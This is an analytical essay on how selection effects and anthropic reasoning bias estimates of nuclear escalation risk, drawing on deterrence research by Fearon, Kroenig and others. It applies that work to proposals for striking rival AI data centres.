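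Jack's survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, because survival is more likely when they are. It can seem wrong for him to learn from this, since he, unlike Jill, could not have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth, and his evidence could only have come out one way. Thomas answers with the example of Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns little about whether the pond has smaller ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but in the second she can learn from the net that limited her catch. Jack can learn from his survival in the same way.

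Dynomight's blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024) makes the same point with an imagined dinner party. Each guest picks a revolver from a box in which half are fully loaded and half are empty, then pulls the trigger. A guest who survives knows that the gun is empty, even though a dead guest could not have learned anything. If instead every revolver has bullets in three of its six chambers, a surviving guest learns nothing about the gun, because the guest already knew how many bullets it held.

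A more technical dispute concerns what people should infer from being alive at a particular time. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who might have lived, which gives more weight to worlds with more people.

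Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, worked through both assumptions in online comments on Thomas's paper. In his example, the world lasts at most two periods, and the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 50% or zero. During the first period, the dangerous case has a probability of 50% under self-indication. Under self-sampling the probability is 60%, because a larger share of people live early in worlds that may end early. Anyone who reaches the second period should lower the probability to one third under either assumption, just as they would if the danger were rain and the day had stayed dry.

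*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, another blog post, applies self-sampling to the Cold War. It compares a high-risk case, in which humanity had a 1% chance of surviving, with a low-risk case, in which it had a 90% chance. If the two cases start out equally likely, humanity's survival lowers the probability of the high-risk case from 50% to 1.1%.

The objection is harder to dismiss if there are many inhabited planets. Our planet supports life, as it must for us to be here, but that tells us little about whether most planets do. Perhaps our survival is just as uninformative. Trammell replies that Earth's long record would be poor evidence about other planets but is good evidence that Earth itself is safe, not merely lucky. A government deciding whether to attack a rival needs to know only the risk on Earth.

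That reply works less well if every planet shares the same unknown risk, because some planets will survive whatever the risk is. In Trammell's example, the self-sampling assumption would then put the probability of the dangerous case at about 37% with two planets and 40% with very many, instead of one third, but both figures are still well below 50%. The strong form of the anthropic shadow requires the probability to stay at 50%, and for that people would have to reason as if they were picked at random only from those alive at the same point in history. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses that rule.

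### Nuclear war would leave observers

The case for an anthropic shadow is strongest when an event would cause extinction, and a nuclear war would probably fall well short of that. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* judges that even a nuclear winter would be very unlikely to kill everyone directly. The poster adds that much larger arsenals could make extinction more likely. A reader of the "luckiest timeline" post likewise replied that none of the disasters it mentions would have ended humanity. If so, historians would survive a nuclear war, and the clash that started it would feature prominently in their records.

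*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by an undergraduate philosophy student, tries to extend the anthropic shadow argument to wars that leave survivors. It assumes that many versions of our world exist and that a global nuclear war cuts the population by 95%. Most people alive today would then live in worlds that had avoided such a war, just as most inhabitants of two volcanic islands live on the one that has not recently erupted. The essay concludes that our peaceful history gives little reason to think the risk was low.

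The essay's assumptions weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it. Suppose we want to know whether the chance of a global nuclear war by now was 95%, as the essay assumes, or 5%. Normally, the absence of war would favour the lower figure by 19 to 1. If each possible world counts in proportion to its current population, about 51% of people would find no war in their past if the chance was 95%, and 99.7% would if it was 5%. The evidence then favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1.

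This large reduction depends on there being many worlds, on the disputed rule about who counts, and on the war being extremely deadly. Nuclear use after a limited strike could kill far fewer people. A war that killed 50 million would leave more than 99% of the world's population alive, and the ratio would stay very close to 19 to 1 even if the essay's other assumptions hold. A single warhead fired at a military base would have almost no effect on who is around to study the record.

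The shadow would also be a poor explanation of why past clashes stopped. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares it to telling someone soaked by a sprinkler that they would not be asking why they were wet if they had stayed dry. That is true, but it does not help them find out who turned on the sprinkler. A government planning a strike needs to know what restrained earlier leaders and whether the same thing would restrain its rival.

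### Sixty-two quiet years

Once we accept that survival is ordinary evidence, we still have to decide how much it should change our minds. In Dynomight's example, an analyst just after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 thinks that the crisis had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, and that each year brings a 4% chance of another crisis as severe. Multiplying the two gives a 1% risk of nuclear war each year. Then 62 years pass without a nuclear war. At a constant 1% risk, the chance of that would be about 54%, so the outcome is unsurprising, but it would be more likely if the risk were lower.

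How far the estimate should fall depends on the analyst's prior. If the prior is broad, meaning the analyst thinks the yearly risk could easily be well above or below 1%, the best estimate falls to about 0.64%. If the prior is narrow, concentrated close to 1%, the estimate falls only to about 0.99%, and an analyst who was certain of the 1% figure would not change it.

These results show how much confidence a narrow prior requires. If both priors are beta distributions, which statisticians often use for an unknown probability, the broad one is equivalent to about 109 years of observation with one war, and the narrow one to roughly 4,400 years with 44 wars. Nobody has anything like 4,400 years' experience of nuclear rivalry. Dynomight also favours a broad prior, arguing that the politics that might lead to nuclear war are too complicated for such precision. The quiet years should therefore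 lower the estimate somewhat. Another thousand quiet years would lower it far more, to about 0.1% under the broad prior.

Dynomight compares the reasoning to that of someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and declares it safe after a few months without an accident. A friend might say, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Dynomight thinks the friend really means that there were strong reasons to expect danger, and that a few accident-free months are too little evidence to outweigh them. People who distrust the record of limited clashes can make the same argument without appealing to the anthropic shadow.

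The example also concerns the risk per year, while a decision about a strike depends on the risk per clash. A low yearly risk could mean that clashes rarely go nuclear, or only that nuclear powers rarely clash. There has been about one undisputed clash per decade since 1969. If all the danger came from such clashes, a yearly risk of 0.64% would imply a risk of about 6% per clash. Much of the danger surely comes from crises and false alarms, so the risk per clash could be far lower, but we cannot separate these sources of risk from the quiet years alone.

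### Picking clashes by how they ended

The way an analyst chooses cases distorts the record far more than the analyst's own survival does. Thomas illustrates this with David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David seeks out ten people who follow the diet and have reached 100. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence for the diet, because he could probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random from those who follow the diet, and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it.

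An analyst who collects examples of limited clashes is doing what David did when he sought out centenarians. Suppose the risk of nuclear use is either 1% or 50% per clash. Six clashes picked because they stayed limited will include no nuclear use at either risk, so they can't help the analyst decide between the two. If the analyst instead takes the first six clashes, whatever their outcome, the chance that none goes nuclear is 94% at the lower risk and less than 2% at the higher. Finding no nuclear use in those six would therefore favour the lower risk by about 60 to 1.

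Both methods currently produce the same list, because the six undisputed armed clashes between nuclear-armed states, from the Ussuri to May 2025, all stayed limited. The list can support an estimate of how often clashes go nuclear only because a clash that had gone nuclear would have been counted too. So the absence of nuclear use does not by itself make the list biased. But citing Kargil and Galwan as examples of fighting that stayed limited, without asking whether they are typical, gives no basis for saying how often fighting stays limited.

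The choice matters more for escalation to a larger conventional war, because there the two methods can give different lists. An analyst who defines "limited" strictly might leave out Kargil, which counts as a war under the usual academic definition, and then report that no clash between nuclear powers had ever become a war. To avoid this, the analyst has to define a clash by how the fighting began, before looking at how it ended.

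Even a careful count will miss some clashes because governments hide them, as Moscow and Washington did with their air combat over Korea. Governments could hardly hide a nuclear attack, so the missing clashes almost certainly did not involve nuclear use, and adding them would lower the estimated risk per clash.

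## How states choose which clashes to start

Leaders choose which clashes to start, which can bias even a complete list of them. Political scientists ran into a similar problem around 1990, when two pairs of researchers studied many of the same crises and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether threats prevent attacks.

### A dispute over 58 crises

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state warned the first not to attack. In 1961, for example, Iraq threatened Kuwait and Britain came to Kuwait's defence. Huth and Russett judged that the warning worked in 34 of them. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, accepted only about ten of the cases and found at most two successes.

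Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein that deterrence succeeds when a challenger considers an attack but drops the idea because a warning persuades it that attacking would do it too much harm. They disagreed about how to tell what a government intended. Huth and Russett relied on outward signs, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that leaders seriously meant to attack. They excluded the Moroccan crisis of 1911, for example, because they believed Germany had never seriously considered attacking France. Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) that documents showing leaders' intentions are unavailable for a number of the cases, and that keeping only challengers with serious intentions biases the sample.

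A warning that works early may stop a government before it draws up war plans, so a researcher who requires proof of such plans will tend to discard successes. But researchers can also easily count successes that never happened. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from a Dutch think tank, notes that a state that did not attack may never have intended to, or may have held back for reasons unrelated to the threat. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) mentions the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held and China shelled. One study counted it as a success for deterrence, another counted it as a failure, and a third left it out as not acute enough.

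Achen and Snidal had a deeper objection to studies that test deterrence only on crises. A crisis begins only when deterrence has failed to prevent a challenge, so these studies leave out the cases where it worked so well that nobody made a threat. This is like judging a vaccine only by the people who caught the disease. Achen and Snidal valued case studies as a source of ideas but called these tests "so biased as to be useless".

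### Fearon's model, move by move

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that both pairs had missed how differently deterrence works before and after a challenge. General deterrence keeps a rival from making a threat in the first place. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a rival that has already made one. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, had set out a model of a crisis with four moves:

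1. The challenger decides whether to make a threat. If it does not, nothing changes.
2. The defender decides whether to answer with a counter-threat, such as mobilising its troops.
3. The challenger decides whether to carry out its threat or back down.
4. If the challenger acts, the defender decides whether to fight.

General deterrence fails if the challenger makes a threat at the first move. Immediate deterrence fails if the challenger acts at the third move despite a counter-threat.

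Each government knows how willing it is to fight but can only guess about the other. Threats carry information because leaders who make one in public and then back down pay a political price at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. Consider an opportunist, a challenger that wants a cheap gain and will back down if it meets resistance. Let *a* be the value of the disputed issue to the opportunist, *r* its audience cost, and *q* the chance that the defender makes a counter-threat. In the model, a defender that makes no counter-threat gives way, so the opportunist can expect to gain:

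(1 − q) × a − q × r

This is positive only if q is less than a ÷ (a + r). If the issue is worth as much as the audience cost, an opportunist will make a threat only when it thinks the chance of a counter-threat is below one half. A determined challenger, which would rather fight than back down, may make a threat even when it is almost sure of resistance. So when challengers expect more resistance, fewer opportunists make threats, and the remaining challengers are more determined on average.

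A simplified example shows how this affects the historical record. Two defenders each face 100 potential challengers, of which 80 are opportunists and 20 are determined. Each opportunist's audience cost equals the value it places on the issue. Challengers correctly expect the first defender to make a counter-threat 20% of the time and the second 80%.

| | Weakly committed defender | Strongly committed defender |
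|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 100 | 20 |
| Counter-threats | 20 | 16 |
| Counter-threats that work | 16 | 0 |
| Success rate in crises | 80% | 0% |

The strongly committed defender has the worse record in crises, although its reputation prevented 80 challenges. Its counter-threats are also more credible, since there is little point in bluffing against a challenger that is ready to fight. Fearon stresses that credible threats do not cause failure, and in any given crisis a more credible threat should still work better. But across many crises, defenders tend to make their most credible threats against the challengers that are hardest to stop.

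This could explain the dispute over the 58 crises. Lebow and Stein required serious intentions and credible threats, so they kept the crises in which immediate deterrence was most likely to fail. Fearon's model predicts a low success rate in such crises, so the low rate they found does not show that threats are generally useless.

### Venezuela in 1903 and Europe in 1914

Fearon illustrates the filter with two crises that Germany entered. In one, which ended in 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and thought the United States was very unlikely to resist. The United States then massed warships in the Caribbean, and President Theodore Roosevelt issued veiled warnings. Historians still argue over whether the warnings amounted to a proper threat of war, but Germany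 agreed to arbitration.

In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was roughly as likely to intervene as not, and he accepted the risk. When Russia mobilised, German leaders had little doubt that it would fight, yet they did not stop. The Russian threat was far more credible than the American one had been, but it was much less effective because German leaders had already taken the danger into account when they decided to back Austria-Hungary.

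Britain's part in the same crisis also fits the pattern. German leaders thought Britain was less likely to intervene than Russia. After a fairly clear British warning reached Berlin on 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but too late to matter. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes his shift more to Russia's partial mobilisation than to the warning. Fearon accepts that the evidence is supportive but not decisive, because it depends partly on guesses about what an earlier British warning would have achieved.

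### What states chose to contest with nuclear powers

The model also predicts that a state facing a much stronger defender will avoid issues the defender obviously cares about and pick ones where the defender's interest is in doubt. Fearon tested this on the 24 crises since 1945 in the data. Warnings worked in 12 of the 15 cases in which the defender had nuclear weapons, but in only two of the nine in which it did not.

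Fearon finds at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have made the challenger back off: Berlin in 1948 and the crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954–55. Challengers seem instead to have avoided the vital interests of nuclear powers. Most challenges to these powers probed distant or uncertain interests, as when Guatemala threatened Belize, which Britain defended. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine defenders without nuclear weapons.

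The test is small, and every case concerned the defence of a third country. Both challenger and defender had nuclear weapons in only one case, China's 1979 attack on Vietnam despite a Soviet warning. Fearon also found, as the model predicts, that warnings failed more often when the defender had an alliance with the threatened state, because only determined challengers would take on a known ally. The model predicts the same effect for trade, but defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were both more likely to fight and more likely to deter. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, which uses a new data set for 1895 to 1985, reports results consistent with selection. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, warn that ordinary regressions can mislead when they leave out this kind of strategic choice.

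Still, the pattern fits the list of limited clashes, most of which took place on disputed borders. If challengers usually avoid what a nuclear power values most, its mild responses to past attacks are weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack on something vital, which may well include a leading AI project on its own soil.

### A worked example for strikes

The same logic applies to strikes, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose leaders have 100 occasions to strike a nuclear-armed rival. A strike would carry a 2% risk of escalating to full-scale war, conventional or nuclear, on 20 of those occasions and a 30% risk on the other 80. Leaders can usually tell which is which. They strike on 18 of the safer occasions and, through misjudgement, on two of the dangerous ones.

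The average risk of the strikes they make is:

(18 × 2% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 20 = 4.8%

The average over all 100 occasions is:

(20 × 2% + 80 × 30%) ÷ 100 = 24.4%

The chance that all 20 strikes stay limited, leaving historians with no record of escalation to full-scale war, is 0.98^18 × 0.7^2, or about 34%. From that record, the usual formula would give historians a 95% upper limit of 14% on the risk per strike. That limit holds for strikes that leaders choose this carefully, but it is well below the average risk across the occasions they faced. Although only two of the 20 strikes are misjudged, those two account for more than 60% of the expected escalations.

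The size of the gap depends on how well leaders judge the danger:

| Safer occasions chosen | Dangerous occasions chosen | Average risk per strike | Chance that all 20 stay limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 16 | 24.4% | 0.3% |

The bottom row shows the average result if leaders chose at random. If the underlying risks were this high, 20 strikes without escalation to full-scale war would be strong evidence that leaders had chosen well. Six strikes, the number of undisputed limited clashes on record, would be much weaker evidence. All six would stay limited about 74% of the time with careful choice and about 19% with random choice, a ratio of roughly four to one. Strikes could also have stayed limited because they were never very dangerous. Outcomes alone cannot distinguish good judgement from low risk, and only low risk would protect a government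 that chose its strikes differently.

### Why a fixed line is more dangerous

A government that commits itself to a fixed rule for strikes can no longer wait for a safer moment or let a dangerous case pass. Suppose it commits to bombing a rival's data centres whenever the rival begins an intelligence recursion, the trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. If the rival does so on all 100 occasions in the example, the risk that a strike escalates to full-scale war rises from 4.8% to 24.4%, and the expected number of such escalations rises from about one to more than 24.

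Defenders of a fixed line would object that if the threat is credible, the rival will hardly ever cross the line, so the government will hardly ever have to strike. That could outweigh the higher risk per strike. But at a risk of 24.4% per strike, the rival would have to cross the line fewer than four times, instead of 100, for the total danger to fall below that of the 20 chosen strikes.

Fearon's filter makes this even harder. A rival that crosses a well-known line expects to be attacked and has decided to accept that. The more credible the threat, the more determined such a rival is likely to be, and the more forcefully it may respond. If every remaining crossing carried a 30% risk, the limit would be three crossings. The rival would also choose when to cross, and could put its nuclear forces on alert first.

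*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examines the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. It suggests that the early stages may be the most volatile, because in many crises neither side yet understands the other's red lines. Publishing a clear red line would reduce the risk of a rival crossing it by accident. But an intelligence recursion is harder to observe than a troop movement, and two governments could easily disagree about whether one had begun.

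A government could announce a red line and privately keep the option not to enforce it. That would preserve some of the protection that comes from choosing each strike separately, but a rival that suspected this would have less reason to respect the line.

### When the most determined states fight

The bias runs the other way if leaders fight mainly when the stakes are high. In a reversed version of the example, 80 occasions have low stakes and a 2% risk of escalation to full-scale war, while 20 have high stakes and a 30% risk. Leaders strike on two of the low-stakes occasions and 18 of the high-stakes ones. Their strikes carry an average risk of 27.2%, compared with 7.6% over all 100 occasions. The strikes they chose not to make would then have been much safer, on average, than the ones in the record.

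In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that states that stay in a crisis as it intensifies are likely to be deeply committed, because less committed states have already given up. They count only ten occasions since 1945 on which a state used a nuclear threat to demand a change in the status quo. Two were Soviet threats against China during the 1969 crisis, and Downes and Glaser judge that the second plausibly worked. So at least one of the six undisputed clashes, the one in 1969, was a serious confrontation rather than one carefully chosen because it seemed safe.

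The clashes on record are safer than the strikes that never happened if leaders respond mainly to the danger they foresee. They are more dangerous if leaders respond mainly to the stakes and high stakes also make the victim more likely to hit back hard. Both effects can occur in the same crisis. A government may start with a minor issue because it looks safe, then find after several rounds of threats that only the most determined participants remain. In either case, leaders can't screen out dangers they can't foresee, such as a false radar warning.

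Fearon's evidence suggests that caution has mattered more in choosing which issues to contest with nuclear powers. This makes it somewhat more likely that the record understates the average risk across all the strikes leaders considered. The best check would be to compare the strikes leaders launched with those they rejected, and archives document some of the rejected ones.

A government deciding whether to attack AI facilities would probably give the stakes more weight than governments did in most past clashes, so it might accept risks that earlier leaders refused.

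Selection also depends on whether the victim had a chance to stay out of the clash. Downes and Glaser distinguish crises in which the target could see a nuclear threat coming and withdraw from those in which the threat came as a surprise. A bombing without warning would resemble the second kind, because the victim could not have avoided the confrontation. Its government might be timid or extremely determined, and the attacker would find out only after the strike. If the attacker had given a public warning, the victim would more likely be a state that had already decided to take the risk.

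### Fearon on preventive attack in the AI race

Fearon has since applied his views on deterrence to AI, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand. Perfect missile defence would be harder still, and a rival could smuggle bombs in.

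Fearon concludes that the risk of one state gaining a decisive military advantage from AGI is not high enough to warrant "intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks". This challenges the main motive for bombing a rival's data centres. He accepts that AI could temporarily weaken a country's ability to retaliate, but expects countries to find ways to restore it, though the arms race could itself be dangerous.

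Fearon also warns against trying to coerce a nuclear power over something it considers vital. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, wars between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. With nuclear weapons they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. After a strike on its main AI project, a government might care at least as much about defending itself as the attacker did about stopping the project.

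He also does not expect leaders to be able to use AI to determine which strikes are safe. Even a very capable system could not predict whether a war between the United States and China would escalate to nuclear use, because too many unseen interactions affect the outcome. It might estimate a probability, but there have been no such wars to test the estimate against, so leaders would still have to judge the danger of each strike themselves.

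In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If both governments shared Fearon's view, neither would have much reason to bomb the other's data centres or to risk nuclear war over losing its own. If both thought AGI would determine who dominates the world, each would have a strong motive to strike and an equally strong one to retaliate. The safest project to attack would be one that the attacker feared and the victim did not greatly value, but few governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they valued so little.

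## Statistical studies that try to correct for selection

If leaders' choices determine which crises enter the record, researchers can try to model those choices along with the results. Several political scientists have done this, mostly to learn whether nuclear weapons help a state win crises or avoid wars. They still disagree about basic findings, even though they have far more cases than the six undisputed clashes. The additional cases are crises in which nobody fired a shot or only one side had nuclear weapons.

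### How a selection model works

The economist James Heckman set out the standard method of correcting for selection in 1979. Labour economists use it to study wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. People who would earn very little are less likely to take a job, so recorded wages are higher than what people without jobs could expect to earn. The method uses one equation for whether a person works and another for what the job pays.

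For crises, the two equations look like this:

entry score = measured reasons to start a crisis + *u*

outcome score = measured reasons to win it + *e*

A crisis happens if the entry score is above zero, and the challenger wins it if the outcome score is also above zero. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything that researchers could not measure, such as a leader's private determination. If determination makes leaders more willing to start a crisis and to hold out in it, *u* and *e* rise together, and the leaders in the record are more determined than leaders in general. The model estimates the correlation between the two terms and uses it to correct the second equation. If they are unrelated, selection on unmeasured causes does not bias the results, and researchers can study the crises alone.

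To estimate that link reliably, researchers need something that affects how often leaders enter crises but has no effect of its own on how crises end. Suppose leaders consider striking a rival on 2,000 otherwise similar occasions, 1,000 in stormy weather and 1,000 in clear weather. Storms make strikes harder, so in stormy weather leaders launch only the ones that look safest.

| Weather | Occasions | Strikes | Full-scale wars that follow | Risk per strike |
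|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Clear | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 10% |

In clear weather, leaders presumably launch the same kind of safe strikes as in storms, plus 600 that a storm would have made them drop. Those 600 account for the other 76 wars, a risk of about 13% each. Comparing clear and stormy weather therefore shows how dangerous the strikes that leaders avoid on stormy days are. Strikes that they forgo even in clear weather are probably more dangerous still, though that is a guess.

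This works only if weather has no effect on what happens after a strike. If storms also ground the victim's bombers, they may prevent some retaliation, and part of the difference between 2% and 10% would then be due to the weather rather than leaders' choices.

Most real factors have the same defect. Neighbours get into more crises than distant states, but a shared border also makes it easier for fighting to spread. Alliances affect whether a state gets into a crisis, but allies may also join the war. In Fearon's model, leaders weigh everything they can observe about a rival before they make a threat, so almost anything that predicts entry will also affect the outcome. Without a suitable factor, the software still produces an answer, but it depends on an assumed distribution for *u* and *e*, usually a bell curve, which nobody can check against crises that never happened.

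### Whether the larger arsenal wins

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises. He treats a crisis as a contest in which each side accepts a growing risk of nuclear war until one gives way. The side with more warheads expects to suffer less in such a war, so it can tolerate more risk and should win more often. Kroenig found that the side with more warheads did win more often, even after he controlled for conventional military strength and for selection into crises.

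Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability not Superiority* and counted 26 disputes, half the number of pairings, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If each dispute appears once from each side, the second entry adds almost no information, because one side's win is usually the other's loss. Unless the researcher corrects for this, counting every case twice makes a result look about 1.4 times as precise as it is. A pattern that chance would produce 17% of the time would then look like one that chance would produce only 5% of the time, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Higgins and colleagues argue that Kroenig understated the uncertainty and that his finding depends on choices about coding and modelling.

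Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in the chapter *Standoffs*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo under threat of force. Some demands came from several states at once, so the episodes yield 242 pairings of challenger and target. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and the others 32%. After adjusting for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, they estimated success rates of 29% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Having more warheads than the target did not help either.

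They worried that nuclear powers might make threats mainly over the hardest issues, which would hide any advantage their weapons gave them, so they checked in three ways. First, they compared the issues at stake. Only 51% of the nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72% for other states, and several of the failed threats were over things the target could have given up with little loss, such as the crew of the captured American ship *Pueblo*. Second, they looked separately at high-stakes and low-stakes crises. Third, they modeled jointly whether a state made a threat and whether the threat worked. The main result held each time.

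These checks make it less likely that selection explains the result, but they measure the stakes crudely. America's 2001 demand that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden would presumably count as low-stakes, because it concerned neither territory nor who ruled the country.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Kroenig looked only at crises with nuclear weapons on both sides and asked whether the state with the larger arsenal won. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compared nuclear-armed challengers with challengers that had no nuclear weapons. Their lists contain only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three count as successes, namely a Soviet threat to Britain over Suez in 1956 and American threats to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and 1970. Seven cases are too few to confirm or refute Kroenig's finding.

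The studies also define success differently. Kroenig took his cases from the ICB crisis project, which records which side won, by whatever means. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. In the Congo in 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages, and Moscow denounced the operation. The ICB data list this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Studies that use such data also often count the Gulf War of 1991 as an American win, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat because Iraq left Kuwait only after a war.

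Danilovic's *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* adds compromise to success and failure as a possible outcome of attempts to deter an attack on another state. Compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power, a pattern that even careful sorting into success and failure can hide. The study also found, as selection would predict, that more powerful states were less likely to give way. The extra category matters for cases like the Cuban missile crisis, which Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists record as an American success even though President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

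Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in a 2013 post on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*. He pointed out that conventional strength, the stakes and almost every other variable in their main results failed to predict success. Where their supplementary results were significant, weaker states seemed to do better. He called this "nothing short of bizarre" and blamed the data. A reader suggested that weak states avoid crises unless the odds are good, which would raise their success rate. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests had ruled out selection.

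The reader's suggestion deserves more weight than Kroenig gave it. Fearon's model roughly implies that hardly anything should predict success in a crisis, because leaders take strength into account before they enter one. Results that fit this pattern don't show that nuclear weapons are useless, since the weapons may already have influenced which crises happened. A joint model of crisis entry and outcomes could in principle separate these explanations, but only with a good measure of entry.

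More recent work has not settled the matter. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that statistical studies of nuclear superiority have produced conflicting results. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reviews declassified documents on four crises that advocates of superiority cite, including those of 1969 and Kargil. It argues that the advocates neglected some sources and read others selectively.

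### Crises that states chose and crises that surprised them

Most cases in these data sets involve no nuclear threat. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, the political scientist Dan Reiter compares such cases to a traffic officer directing cars, whose gun probably has no influence on which way people drive. Downes and Glaser found nuclear threats in only 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's pairings with a nuclear-armed challenger and 17% of Kroenig's.

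Downes and Glaser therefore studied only actual nuclear threats, ten in all, and judged that three plausibly worked. Six of the ten came in crises that the target could have left before the threat was made. In those, selection should make the balance of forces matter little to the outcome, which should depend more on how each side signals its resolve during the crisis. In the other four, the target did not expect a nuclear threat, so the nuclear balance should matter more. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example, since its leaders did not know an atomic bomb existed. Downes and Glaser also put Cuba partly in this group, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought he could install missiles there before Washington noticed.

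Two of the four surprise threats worked, compared with one of the other six. That fits the theory, but a split at least this favourable to surprise would occur by chance one time in three if surprise made no difference. The study is useful mainly because it explains why an average over both groups could mislead. In June 2026, Downes and Glaser published a later version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, which still argues that the wider debate does not properly account for selection.

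They also considered a less visible kind of success, in which a state gives way before its rival demands anything, leaving no crisis to study. They think this has probably never happened, because a concession large enough to matter would be easy to notice and a state would usually do better to wait for the threat. This reasoning is plausible for concessions, but it does not extend to strikes that leaders quietly dropped, which may leave no public trace.

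### How states answer the first move

Beardsley and colleagues come closest to addressing what a victim does after an attack. For each of their 300 crises, they recorded whether the challenger's first move, the defender's response and the challenger's next move were violent. They then estimated two linked equations, one for the defender's response and one for the challenger's next move, to allow for unmeasured causes that affect both.

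This resembles the selection model described above but solves a different problem. Both equations begin after the first move, so neither accounts for confrontations that never started. The results are useful for describing how states behave in crises that occurred, but linking the equations does not make those crises representative of all the ones leaders considered.

Beardsley and colleagues tested 18 predictions and confirmed five. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger had high military spending or many allies. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that restraint by a visibly strong state does not look like weakness. Challengers with good human rights records were also more likely to answer restraint with restraint, perhaps because their publics dislike unnecessary violence. If none of the 18 relationships existed, tests at the usual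 5% level would still confirm about one by chance. Five is more than luck would normally produce, but any single finding could be a fluke.

Two results about stakes were the opposite of what was predicted. States were more likely to answer violence with violence when their opponent had little at stake, and less likely to do so when the opponent faced grave damage or a threat to its existence. In 36 of the crises, the actors saw little threat but still used violence in all three moves. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that states hit back more freely when they think the fighting cannot grow into a major war, though they call the finding speculative.

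A supporter of MAIM could take some encouragement from this, because a state that bombed a data centre out of fear for its survival would have a lot at stake, and its victim might therefore hesitate to retaliate. But the victim might also believe its own survival was at risk. The data are also a poor guide to nuclear-armed rivals, since few ICB crises have had nuclear powers on both sides. And because the study records only whether a move was violent, it counts a brief exchange of fire the same as an invasion.

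### How one war can change the answer

Other studies use data on all pairs of states, year by year, to test whether pairs fight less when both states have nuclear weapons. This avoids choosing cases by whether a crisis occurred. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states had fewer wars but more low-level fighting. His results seemed to support the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight on a small scale when both sides know that a large war would be ruinous.

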